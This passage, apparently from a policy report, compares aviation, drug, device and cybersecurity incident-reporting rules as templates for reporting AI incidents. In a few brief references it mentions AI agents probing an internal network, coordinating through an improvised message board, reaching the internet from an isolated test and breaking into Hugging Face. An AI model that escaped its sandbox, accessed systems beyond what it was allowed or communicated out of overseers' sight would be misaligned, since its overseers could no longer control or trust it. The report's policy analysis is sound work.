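- an airliner landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway;
- a collision-avoidance warning that the crew must obey to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft.

An airline can recognise all of these without tracing any harm that followed. Part 830 also contains a trigger based on harm, for damage to other property above $25,000, but it is one of many.

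The first notice is brief, and the operator needs to include only the details it has. The operator must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but after a listed incident it files one only if the NTSB asks. It must also preserve flight recordings, maintenance records and internal documents about the event, so investigators can examine an incident later without requiring a long report on every one.

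A list can leave out dangerous events. The United crew's near miss would probably fall outside Part 830 even today, because nothing on the aircraft had failed and no other aircraft was involved.

The EU's rules are broader. Mandatory reporting covers events that endanger an aircraft or people, or would if left uncorrected, according to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*. A separate EU regulation lists the types of event that qualify. Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and other professionals must report these events, as must the organisations they work for. An individual has 72 hours to report after becoming aware of an event, and the organisation then has 72 hours after it becomes aware to notify the authority. A report can therefore take six days to reach the authority without anyone missing a deadline.

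These separate deadlines help with a problem that arose at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when different teams knew about different warning signs. Under a similar rule, the staff who saw agents using an improvised message board would have had their own duty to pass this on, whatever the company's leaders knew, though they would still have had to recognise it as reportable.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) also calls for a "just culture", in which employees do not suffer for reporting honest mistakes. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Authorities pool the reports in a central European database, so a regulator in one country can learn from an event in another.

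### Investigations that do not assign blame

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for investigating accidents and serious incidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. The sole purpose of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent future accidents, not to decide who is to blame or who should pay.

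The country where the event occurred normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, who may bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. Investigators therefore have access to the people who understand the aircraft best, but the manufacturer doesn't control the investigation.

In the US, the NTSB investigates but has no power to regulate airlines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* argues that companies are more willing to take part for this reason, and because participants get access to information. The drawback is that the NTSB can only recommend repairs.

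### Confidential reports to NASA

The FAA launched a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, but it could also punish the pilots it wanted to hear from. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that this would discourage pilots from trusting the programme. It therefore asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

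A pilot who has broken a rule gets something in return for reporting. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a violation occurred, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have done;
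- the violation was inadvertent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the event did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.

The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them in enforcement, but it can still act on evidence it gets elsewhere. Reports of accidents and crimes are not confidential, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached. US aviation law defines an accident as an event involving death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, so the protection applies mainly to events that caused no serious harm.

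In the earlier model of disclosure, confidentiality lowers *C*, the cost of disclosing, and relief from penalties raises *B*, the benefit. A pilot may then have good reason to report a mistake even if no one else is likely to discover it. The phrase "should have been aware" also weakens the incentive to ignore signs of a violation, since a pilot who does so can miss the ten-day deadline.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send an alert to an organisation able to fix the problem, after removing anything that identifies the reporter. They combine reports about the same event and select some for fuller analysis, during which they may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, as proof of filing, and destroys the original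 report. The coded, anonymous version goes into a public database.

The table shows how many reports NASA received. The figures come from NASA's briefing and newsletters, including *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), except the 2025 figure, which comes from the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025).

| Period | Reports per month |
|---|---|
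| First months of the programme, 1976 | About 400 |
| March 1996 | 2,568 |
| 2019 average | 8,990 |
| 2020 average | 5,471 |
| 2023 average | 8,841 |
| Early 2025 average | About 11,000 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 |

Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the reports in February 2026, and NASA issued 36 alerts that month. Since 1976 it has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280 reports. Most reports do not lead to an immediate warning, but researchers can still search the database for patterns.

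According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, NASA does not verify the reports. NASA also has no authority to correct the problems they describe, so an alert helps only if the airport, manufacturer or regulator that receives it acts on it.

### Has reporting made flying safer?

In 1996, NASA claimed that the system had "without any doubt" saved lives. Thirty years later, NASA more defensibly acknowledged that the number of accidents the system had prevented was "unknowable".

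The best direct evidence comes from hazards that somebody fixed after an alert. In 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might have trouble seeing in bad weather. The FAA also agreed to correct charts after an alert showed that pilots and controllers had different directions for the same holding pattern. These fixes probably made flying a little safer, but nobody can tell whether either prevented a crash.

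Larger effects of reporting are harder to isolate. The Flight 514 crash also led to terrain warning systems and changes in how controllers talk to pilots (Werfelman, 2024). A pilot with a terrain warning might avoid a mountain even if no earlier crew had reported a near miss there. Aircraft, training and radar have all improved since 1974. But reports may have prompted some of those improvements, so treating them as entirely separate causes could understate the value of reporting.

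European figures are also inconclusive. The EU had a directive on aviation reporting from 2003, and when it replaced that directive in 2014, it noted that the fatal accident rate had stayed fairly constant over the previous decade. This doesn't show that reporting failed, because the rate was already low and might have risen without it, but it is hard to cite that decade as evidence of success.

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, NASA received 39 percent fewer reports than in 2019. The number can also fall because people stop reporting. When monthly reports to a US programme for charter operators fell from 210 to 146 in the first half of 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) suggested that better safety, seasonal changes or lower participation could explain the drop.

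An independent count would help tell these explanations apart. Collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are one of the few cases where researchers have estimated how many events go unreported. A study cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that 91 percent of these collisions reached the FAA's reporting systems. But a bird strike often leaves a carcass or a dent that somebody else can find. The reporting rate may be lower for events such as a misread clearance, which may leave no evidence.

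### What reporting missed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and in both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS could report that the aircraft was behaving strangely, but they couldn't identify MCAS as the cause.

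The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft fought the same nose-down movements, switched off the motor that was causing them and landed safely. In the maintenance log, they mentioned neither the continuous stall warning nor the switches they had used. The aircraft took off again the next morning and crashed. Indonesia's accident investigators later concluded that the earlier flight was a serious incident that required investigation under Annex 13.

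Boeing had information about MCAS that neither crew could have reported. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. Reports from crews and airlines were unlikely to reveal this result because it came from a development test rather than an airline flight.

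Secrecy alone doesn't explain the second crash. Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018, and some US pilots then complained to NASA about how little the manual had told them. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA didn't have everything Boeing knew, but it had enough information to recognise a serious danger, and it still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

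Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. Manufacturers must therefore disclose what they know about a design before anything goes wrong in service. The nearest equivalent for AI developers would be a duty to disclose internal test results, which a duty to report incidents might not cover.

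### What would work for AI

Like aviation regulators, AI regulators could list the events that developers must report, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated. A brief first notice would also suit AI, because staff may know very little on the first day. Requiring developers to preserve the relevant logs would stop them from deleting the evidence on their normal schedule.

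Sending AI reports to a body that doesn't punish could help too, particularly if individual engineers could report in confidence. But a pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to suspend it. An AI developer also fears lawsuits and lost customers, and a regulator's promise not to fine it would not remove those risks. Pilots also have a personal reason to want hazards fixed, because those hazards endanger them too.

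Other parts of the aviation system depend on conditions that AI lacks. Regulators license airlines and know who has to report. They could do the same for the few companies that train frontier models, but not easily for everyone who deploys a model or runs an open-weight one at home. Airliners also carry flight recorders that meet common standards, while AI companies choose what to log.

Aviation regulators can also draw on decades of crashes when they decide which events to list. They know that a fire in flight is dangerous even if the crew puts it out. Nobody has comparable experience of which AI failures tend to come before a disaster, so a first list would include some harmless events and miss some dangerous ones. Even US aviation regulators amended Part 830's notification rule in 1995, 2010 and 2015. An AI list would need similar revisions, and a voluntary channel for reporting events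 that nobody had thought to include.

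## Medicine: pooling reports to find harms no single reporter can see

Some drug harms become visible only when somebody pools reports from many doctors and manufacturers. A doctor whose patient develops liver failure after starting a new drug may never learn whether the drug was responsible, whereas a pilot who has nearly hit a mountain may realise it soon after landing. If the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a doctor with 50 patients on it has about a 99.5 percent chance of seeing no cases. A doctor who does see one could easily blame alcohol or a virus. The manufacturer hears from more doctors, but mostly about its own product, so it may not know how often patients on other drugs have the same problem.

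In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, pools the reports. Its MedWatch system has separate forms for companies, health professionals and consumers. In 2008 the FDA received more than 530,000 reports of suspected harm from drugs, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *Reporting Adverse Drug Events*. Most came from manufacturers, and only about 33,000 went directly to the agency.

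### What drug companies must report

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* gives a company 15 calendar days from when it first receives information about a serious and unexpected reaction to report it to the FDA. Serious reactions include death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. If the label lists only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue still counts as unexpected.

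This is a harm threshold, but it avoids one problem with California's clause on stolen weights, because the company doesn't have to know that its drug caused the harm. The rule covers harmful events associated with a drug "whether or not considered drug related". (For reactions in formal studies, the company reports within 15 days only if it sees a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause.) A company that hears about a case of liver failure can check the label and know the same day whether it has to report. A similar AI rule could require developers to report a user's death when someone links it to a chatbot, and leave the question of cause for later.

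Companies must also report the less alarming reactions, every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year. The FDA needs these routine reports for comparison when it looks for unusual patterns.

The regulation affects both sides of the earlier model of disclosure. A company can report a reaction while denying that its drug caused it, which slightly lowers *C*, the cost of disclosing, although a plaintiff may still use the reported facts. If a company fails to report, the FDA can withdraw approval of the drug, which makes *K*, the extra cost of concealment, very large for a company that depends on one profitable drug. Regulators can't use this penalty against AI developers, who generally don't need approval to release a model.

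### Malfunctions that have hurt nobody

Makers of medical devices have had to report certain malfunctions since a 1984 rule, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005). A hazard is enough to trigger this duty, so it can apply before anyone is hurt. Under *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer must report a malfunction if a recurrence, in the same device or a similar one that it sells, would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to play a part in such harm.

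The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), which is guidance rather than law, explains how to apply this. Manufacturers don't need to estimate the chance of another malfunction, because the FDA presumes that a malfunction that has happened once will happen again. They only have to consider the harm a recurrence could cause. The FDA also reads "likely" broadly, and expects a report if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence "is not remote".

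Suppose a nurse tests a pump before connecting it to a patient, and it delivers ten times the dose she set. She switches to another pump and nobody is harmed. The manufacturer must report the malfunction even if it believes the fault is a one-in-a-million event, because a patient could die if it happened again. It must also report a fault that a technician can fix during routine maintenance, if a recurrence would be dangerous.

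| Event | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected drug reaction | Drug company | 15 calendar days |
| Other drug reactions | Drug company | Quarterly for three years, then annually |
| Death or serious injury that a device may have caused | Device maker | 30 calendar days |
| Device malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it recurs | Device maker | 30 calendar days |
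| Reportable device event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | Device maker | 5 work days |
| Death that a device may have caused | Hospital | 10 work days |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices, but requires only manufacturers and importers to report malfunctions. This roughly matches what each party can judge. A hospital can see that a patient has died, while the manufacturer can better judge how dangerous a fault is. But the manufacturer may not hear about the faulty pump unless the nurse or her hospital chooses to mention it.

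The 30-day clock starts when any employee of the manufacturer learns of a reportable event, so a manufacturer cannot excuse a late report by saying that the knowledge was scattered across teams. The five-day clock starts only when a manager of technical or regulatory staff, or someone who handles incident reports, learns that the event calls for urgent action. That knowledge can come from trend analysis as well as from a single event.

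Manufacturers also have to investigate each event. The regulation treats information as "reasonably known" to a company if the company could get it by contacting the hospital or testing the device. A company therefore can't keep its report vague by not testing a returned pump. This weakens the incentive not to look for problems, but only after the company receives a first complaint.

A comparable AI rule would have made a much easier decision of the one OpenAI's on-call staff faced on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Staff would have had to assume that agents would go out of bounds again and then ask whether serious harm could follow, without having to foresee an attack on Hugging Face. They might still have got the answer wrong.

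But the device rule would need changes before it could cover that event. It applies to devices that a manufacturer markets, and OpenAI was still testing its agents. It also defines a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise "perform as intended". A chatbot's developer can't specify the right answer to every question a user might ask, the way a defibrillator's maker can specify how many shocks a battery should deliver. Depending on how a regulator read "as intended", the rule could cover every wrong answer from a chatbot or almost none. A stolen model hasn't malfunctioned, so the rule would also need a separate reporting trigger for theft.

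Another device rule might transfer more easily to AI. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of corrections and removals* requires manufacturers to tell the FDA when they correct or remove a device to reduce a risk to health. A similar AI rule could apply when a developer withdraws an update or disables a feature for safety reasons. The developer would know it had made that decision and wouldn't have to estimate any harm. However, some developers might put off repairs to avoid reporting them.

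### Calculating a signal

Once the reports are in one place, a regulator needs a way to search them. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) developed a simple method using data from the Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected drug reactions in the UK. The *proportional reporting ratio* is the share of reports on one drug that mention a particular reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs.

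Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports on a new drug, and 20 of them mention liver failure. It also has 100,000 reports on all other drugs, and 200 of those mention liver failure.

| | Mention liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 100,000 | 0.002 |

The ratio is 0.02 / 0.002, or 10. If the new drug were like the others, about two of its 1,000 reports would mention liver failure, so the 20 it received are worth investigating. No doctor had to suspect a pattern. The manufacturer could not have calculated the ratio from its own complaints, because the calculation requires the bottom row of the table.

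Evans and his co-authors counted a result as a signal if there were at least three reports, the ratio was at least 2, and a statistical test suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation. They found 481 signals in data from 1996 to 1998. On further evaluation, they judged that 70 percent were reactions doctors already knew about and 13 percent probably came from the patients' underlying illness. The other 17 percent, about 82 signals, needed more work. The known reactions are somewhat reassuring because they show that the method can find real ones. But someone had to check all the signals to find that most contained nothing new for the regulator.

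The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses the same ratio in its own database. It calls the results "signals of disproportionate reporting", a careful name because the method detects unusual reports, which may not reflect unusual harm.

### Why a ratio of 10 doesn't mean ten times the risk

The ratio doesn't prove that the new drug damages the liver. Doctors might prescribe it mainly to people who already have liver disease, or to people taking another drug that causes the damage. The FDA doesn't require anyone to prove a causal link before reporting, and some reports have too little detail to assess. The FDA also warns about duplicates, which appear when a patient and a manufacturer report the same event. To determine whether the drug is the cause, researchers would have to examine the cases closely or compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't.

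The ratio also doesn't give the rate of liver failure, because it compares reports with other reports and leaves out everyone who took the drug without a problem. Twenty cases among 10,000 patients would be alarming, but 20 among 10 million might be no more than doctors would expect without the drug. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) compare the ratio to an old measure called the proportional mortality ratio, which has the same limitation. If cancer causes a larger share of deaths in one town than in another, the first town may have more cancer deaths or fewer deaths from everything else.

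Reports of other reactions can therefore change the ratio even if the number of liver failures stays the same. If doctors lose interest in reporting the new drug's minor side effects, and total reports fall from 1,000 to 500, the ratio doubles to 20. If the drug also causes nausea and doctors send in 9,000 extra reports about it, liver failure falls to 20 reports in 10,000, the ratio drops to 1, and the signal disappears. An AI developer could hide a signal in the same way, deliberately or not, by reporting thousands of trivial errors along with a few serious ones.

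Publicity also affects the figures. After a newspaper story about a drug and liver failure, doctors are more likely to connect the two and report cases they would once have ignored. *Why are there deadly drugs?* (2015) notes that serious reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, increasing four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. As in aviation, we can't tell from the count alone whether the danger grew or people became more willing to report it.

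### Reports that never arrive

Most reactions never enter the database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked hard for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94 percent, and the middle half of the studies fell between 82 and 98 percent.

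The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report a larger share of serious drug reactions than of minor ones. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95 percent for all reactions and 80 percent for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was 95 percent for serious reactions. In studies of a specific severe reaction to a specific drug, it was 85 percent.

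Other estimates vary widely. A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin comes away from the body. Only 4 percent of 674 episodes over six years reached the national reporting programme. But at a single Australian centre, staff reported 71.6 percent of 81 severe skin reactions. A motivated hospital can apparently do much better than the median, though results from one centre don't show that a whole country could.

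Some doctors notice a reaction and don't report it, and others never recognise one. In a Finnish survey, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, 38 percent of 132 health professionals had not always reported the reactions they suspected. Among the 55 who had never reported one, 78 percent said they would have if they had noticed any. The survey was small and its respondents chose to answer, but it suggests that a stricter duty to report would fix only part of the problem. Training might help with recognition. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

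The 94 percent figure mostly describes busy doctors and nurses, not companies that could lose permission to sell a product, so it doesn't predict how AI developers would behave under a legal duty. But a strict duty on manufacturers doesn't recover the cases that doctors never mentioned, because a company can only report what it hears about. AI developers would have the same trouble with harm that happens after a conversation ends, but less with events in their own logs.

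Heavy under-reporting doesn't necessarily distort the proportional reporting ratio. If doctors report 6 percent of every reaction to every drug, both shares in the calculation stay the same, and so does the ratio. Under-reporting mainly delays detection. A reaction that affects 40 people a year would produce two or three reports a year, so reaching the minimum of three might take more than a year. The ratio becomes misleading when doctors report some drugs or reactions more readily than others, which they probably do.

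### Warnings that companies and the FDA kept

Companies have also failed to pass on warnings they had. The Gray Sheet's *Device malfunctions during routine maintenance are reportable* describes a warning letter that the FDA sent to Zoll Medical, a defibrillator maker, after an inspection. One defibrillator had delivered a shock when someone pressed only one of its discharge buttons. Another had shut down after three shocks, although its batteries were good. Both faults appeared during routine maintenance, so no patient was in danger at the time, and Zoll had not reported either.

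A hospital with one of these defibrillators could not have known about the faults in the others. The FDA held that Zoll should have reported both, because a recurrence could kill or seriously injure someone. The malfunction rule gave the FDA grounds to object before anyone had died, which a harm threshold would not have done. But Zoll didn't file the reports despite the rule, and the FDA sent its letter after an inspection. AI regulators would likewise need some way to find events that developers had not reported.

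A company can also report a reaction in a way that makes it harder to find. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented cases of drug companies disguising the nature of reactions they reported, such as those to dexfenfluramine, a diet drug with a recognised risk of high blood pressure in the lungs. If a company files a severe reaction under the name of a milder one, the case still counts towards the drug's total, but not towards the total for the severe reaction that a regulator is looking for.

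In other cases the FDA had reports that the public couldn't see. Under a programme called Alternative Summary Reporting, it let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of problems it considered well understood, instead of a separate report on each event. The summaries did not appear in the public database that doctors and researchers use, so many device reports stayed out of public view until 2019.

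The summaries made sense because the FDA had little to learn from another report of a familiar fault. But a surgeon who checked the public database could have concluded that a device rarely failed when the FDA had many reports of it failing. An AI regulator that accepts confidential reports could mislead the public in the same way. It could avoid this by publishing the number of reports in each category, even if it keeps the details and the companies' names private.

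### What a similar calculation for AI would need

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a system modelled on this kind of reporting, and suggests that existing regulators could act on some of the system's findings without new powers over AI. Before a regulator could calculate a ratio, developers would have to use the same categories and look equally hard for cases. The regulator couldn't add up cases that one developer files under "delusion" and another under "excessive flattery".

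The regulator would then need data from several developers, for the same reason that the FDA needs reports on other drugs. It would also help to have a count of use, which the proportional reporting ratio does without. Suppose developer A and its competitors report the following figures for chatbots that reinforced a user's delusions:

| | Developer A | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of reinforced delusions | 60 | 90 |
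| All incident reports | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of reports | 3% | 0.3% |
| Conversations | 300 million | 900 million |
| Reported cases per million conversations | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Developer A's proportional reporting ratio is 10, although its rate per conversation is only twice that of the others. The ratio is so high mainly because developer A reports far fewer incidents of other kinds, about 6 per million conversations compared with 33. Its model may be unusually reliable in other respects, or the company may not be reporting those incidents. Either way, the regulator would have a reason to ask about the low rate, which it could not have spotted without the number of conversations.

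An AI developer can count the conversations on its own service almost exactly, whereas a drug company knows how many pills it has sold but not how many people took. Nobody can count the conversations people have with open-weight models on private machines. A regulator would also have to choose a unit for measuring use, since a developer whose users have long conversations would look worse per conversation than per message.

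A drug can stay the same for decades while reports accumulate, but a developer might replace an AI model before anyone has filed a third report on it. An AI regulator could address this by pooling reports on closely related versions, much as the FDA generally treats medical devices as similar if they share a basic design, an intended use and a classification, even when minor features differ. However, a small update can sometimes change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

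Developers' own reports would not be enough, because other people often see the harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study of an emergency department in which health workers' reports identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers found others. A reporting system for AI incidents could similarly accept reports from doctors, users and deployers. It would then need a common case number, or something like it, to avoid counting the same incident more than once.

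Even a well-designed system would take time to detect a harm, because a ratio means little until there are several cases. That delay is tolerable when a chatbot occasionally encourages a delusion, but a regulator can't wait for three thefts of model weights before investigating. The malfunction rule is a better template for rare and severe events because it requires a report the first time something goes wrong.

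## Cybersecurity: deadlines, numerical thresholds and penalties for silence

A company that suffers a data breach is in much the same position as an AI developer whose model has caused trouble. Suppose thieves copy card numbers from an online shop. The shop has the server logs, its customers bear much of the harm, and it risks lawsuits if it tells them. A customer who notices a strange charge six months later can't tell which of dozens of shops the card number was stolen from. Lawmakers have worked on this problem for more than twenty years and tried several reporting triggers, deadlines and penalties.

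### From telling victims to telling authorities

Since July 2003, California law has required businesses to tell California residents when an unauthorised person has acquired, or is reasonably believed to have acquired, their unencrypted personal data. This duty applies even if the business knows of no fraud, so it depends on an event that the business can find in its own records. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold personal records to identity thieves posing as legitimate businesses, wrote to about 35,000 Californians. After a public outcry it wrote to about 110,000 people in other states too. By 2018 all fifty states had passed similar laws. But many of these laws let a company skip the notice if it concludes that harm is unlikely, and it has to judge this without seeing what the thief does with the data.

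The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a company to report a breach to a data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company can send missing details later. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report, so that the authority can check its decisions.

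A case against Twitter helped settle whose awareness of a breach counts. Twitter's US company assessed a bug as a possible data breach on 3 January 2019. Its Irish company, which was legally responsible for European users' data, heard only on 7 January and reported it the next day. The Irish regulator held that the Irish company should have known by 3 January, and fined it €450,000. As under the FDA's rule for device makers, scattered knowledge within the company did not excuse late reporting.

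NIS2, an EU directive covering sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, gives organisations 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Their final report is due a month after the notification. The early warning mainly has to state whether the incident looks malicious and whether it could affect other countries. The directive covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption as well as those that have caused it. Reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability under the directive.

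In the US, public companies must also disclose material incidents to investors. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a company has four business days to do so after determining that an incident is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide this without unreasonable delay, but the four days don't start until it does. A company that takes three weeks to decide may therefore disclose nearly a month after discovery and still meet the deadline.

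The table compares these rules with three others discussed below.

| Rule | Trigger | First deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California breach law | Someone acquires unencrypted personal data | 30 days from discovery, since January 2026 | Affected residents |
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority |
| NIS2 | Incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or considerable damage | 24 hours from awareness | National cyber authority |
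| SEC rule | Incident that the company finds material | 4 business days from that finding | Investors |
| DORA | Incident that meets set criteria | 4 hours from classification, and at most 24 from awareness | Financial regulator |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident | 24 hours from awareness | National response team and EU cyber agency |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | US cyber agency |

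### DORA's numbers, applied to an invented bank

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, comes closest to a rule that an engineer can apply under pressure. A firm must report a "major" incident. An incident qualifies if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of six kinds of threshold, which cover:

- clients and transactions, for example more than 10 percent of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 of them;
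- duration above 24 hours, or downtime above two hours for a critical service;
- costs above €100,000;
- effects in at least two EU countries;
- damage to reputation, such as media coverage;
- loss of data that harms the business or its compliance with regulations.

DORA also requires firms to treat smaller incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Most firms have to check for this every month.

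Suppose a bank's payment app has 600,000 clients, all in one country. A faulty update takes the app down for some of them in March, and the same fault returns in June. Neither outage reaches the press or damages any data.

| | Threshold | March | June | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients affected | Over 10% | 40,000 (6.7%) | 45,000 (7.5%) | 85,000 (14.2%) |
| Downtime | Over 120 minutes | 90 minutes | 70 minutes | 160 minutes |
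| Cost | Over €100,000 | €60,000 | €55,000 | €115,000 |

Neither outage crosses a threshold by itself, but together they cross all three, so the bank has to report. The client total is correct only if the outages affected different people. If they affected mostly the same people, the bank would still have to report because of the downtime and the cost.

Suppose instead that an intruder gets into the app's systems, and the bank catches the intruder before finding any sign of theft. Nobody has lost service and the cost is close to zero. The bank must still report the break-in, because malicious access to a critical system that *may* lead to data loss counts as major without meeting any second threshold. DORA therefore applies numerical thresholds to ordinary failures but requires banks to report break-ins based on the harm that could follow. An AI law could similarly set a numerical threshold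 for harmful chatbot conversations but require a report of every theft of a powerful model's weights.

Numerical thresholds work for banks partly because the harm happens inside the bank's service. A bank can count the clients who couldn't make payments, but a chatbot developer can't tell how many people a user went on to defraud. The rule for adding up incidents also covers only incidents within one firm, so a similar rule for AI would still miss problems spread across several developers.

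### Reporting a flaw when attackers start to use it

The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the closest parallel to a duty on AI developers to report hazards. The Act covers hardware and software that connect to a network, from laptops to industrial equipment. The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, as planned, more than a year before most of the Act's other requirements.

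According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide from NCSC Ireland, the government's cybersecurity centre, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability when it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor is exploiting it. It must also report severe incidents that affect, or could affect, a product's security. An early warning is due within 24 hours and should not wait for a deep technical analysis. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of awareness. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

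If a baby monitor manufacturer learns that burglars are using a flaw to watch people's homes, it must report the flaw even if it doesn't know whose homes they have watched or robbed. It must also warn affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be finding evidence that criminals are using a particular trick to get past a model's safeguards. The developer could report the trick from its own logs, before anyone had traced a victim. But manufacturers can often patch a software flaw, while AI developers have found it hard to block every variation of such a trick. If an AI law set the deadline for the final report by the date of the fix, that report might never be due.

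The Act leaves manufacturers some reason not to look for exploited flaws. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that the duty to report depends on what a manufacturer knows, and that the Act does not require it to search its old products for such flaws. But a customer's complaint or a news story starts the reporting period just as an internal alert does. Such a rule would have mattered in the cases where outsiders noticed an AI incident first, but it wouldn't have helped with the break-ins recorded in Anthropic's unread transcripts.

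It is too early to know whether manufacturers are complying. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that national market surveillance authorities will enforce the reporting duty, and the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the reporting platform opened without a field for the date on which the manufacturer became aware of a vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026). Authorities can't tell from the form alone whether a report met the 24-hour deadline. The Act also provides for voluntary reports, including reports of near misses, but the channel for them wasn't ready either.

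### The American rule that is still waiting

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its main duties have yet to take effect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed detailed rules in April 2024, and the law gave it until October 2025 to finish them. CISA sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

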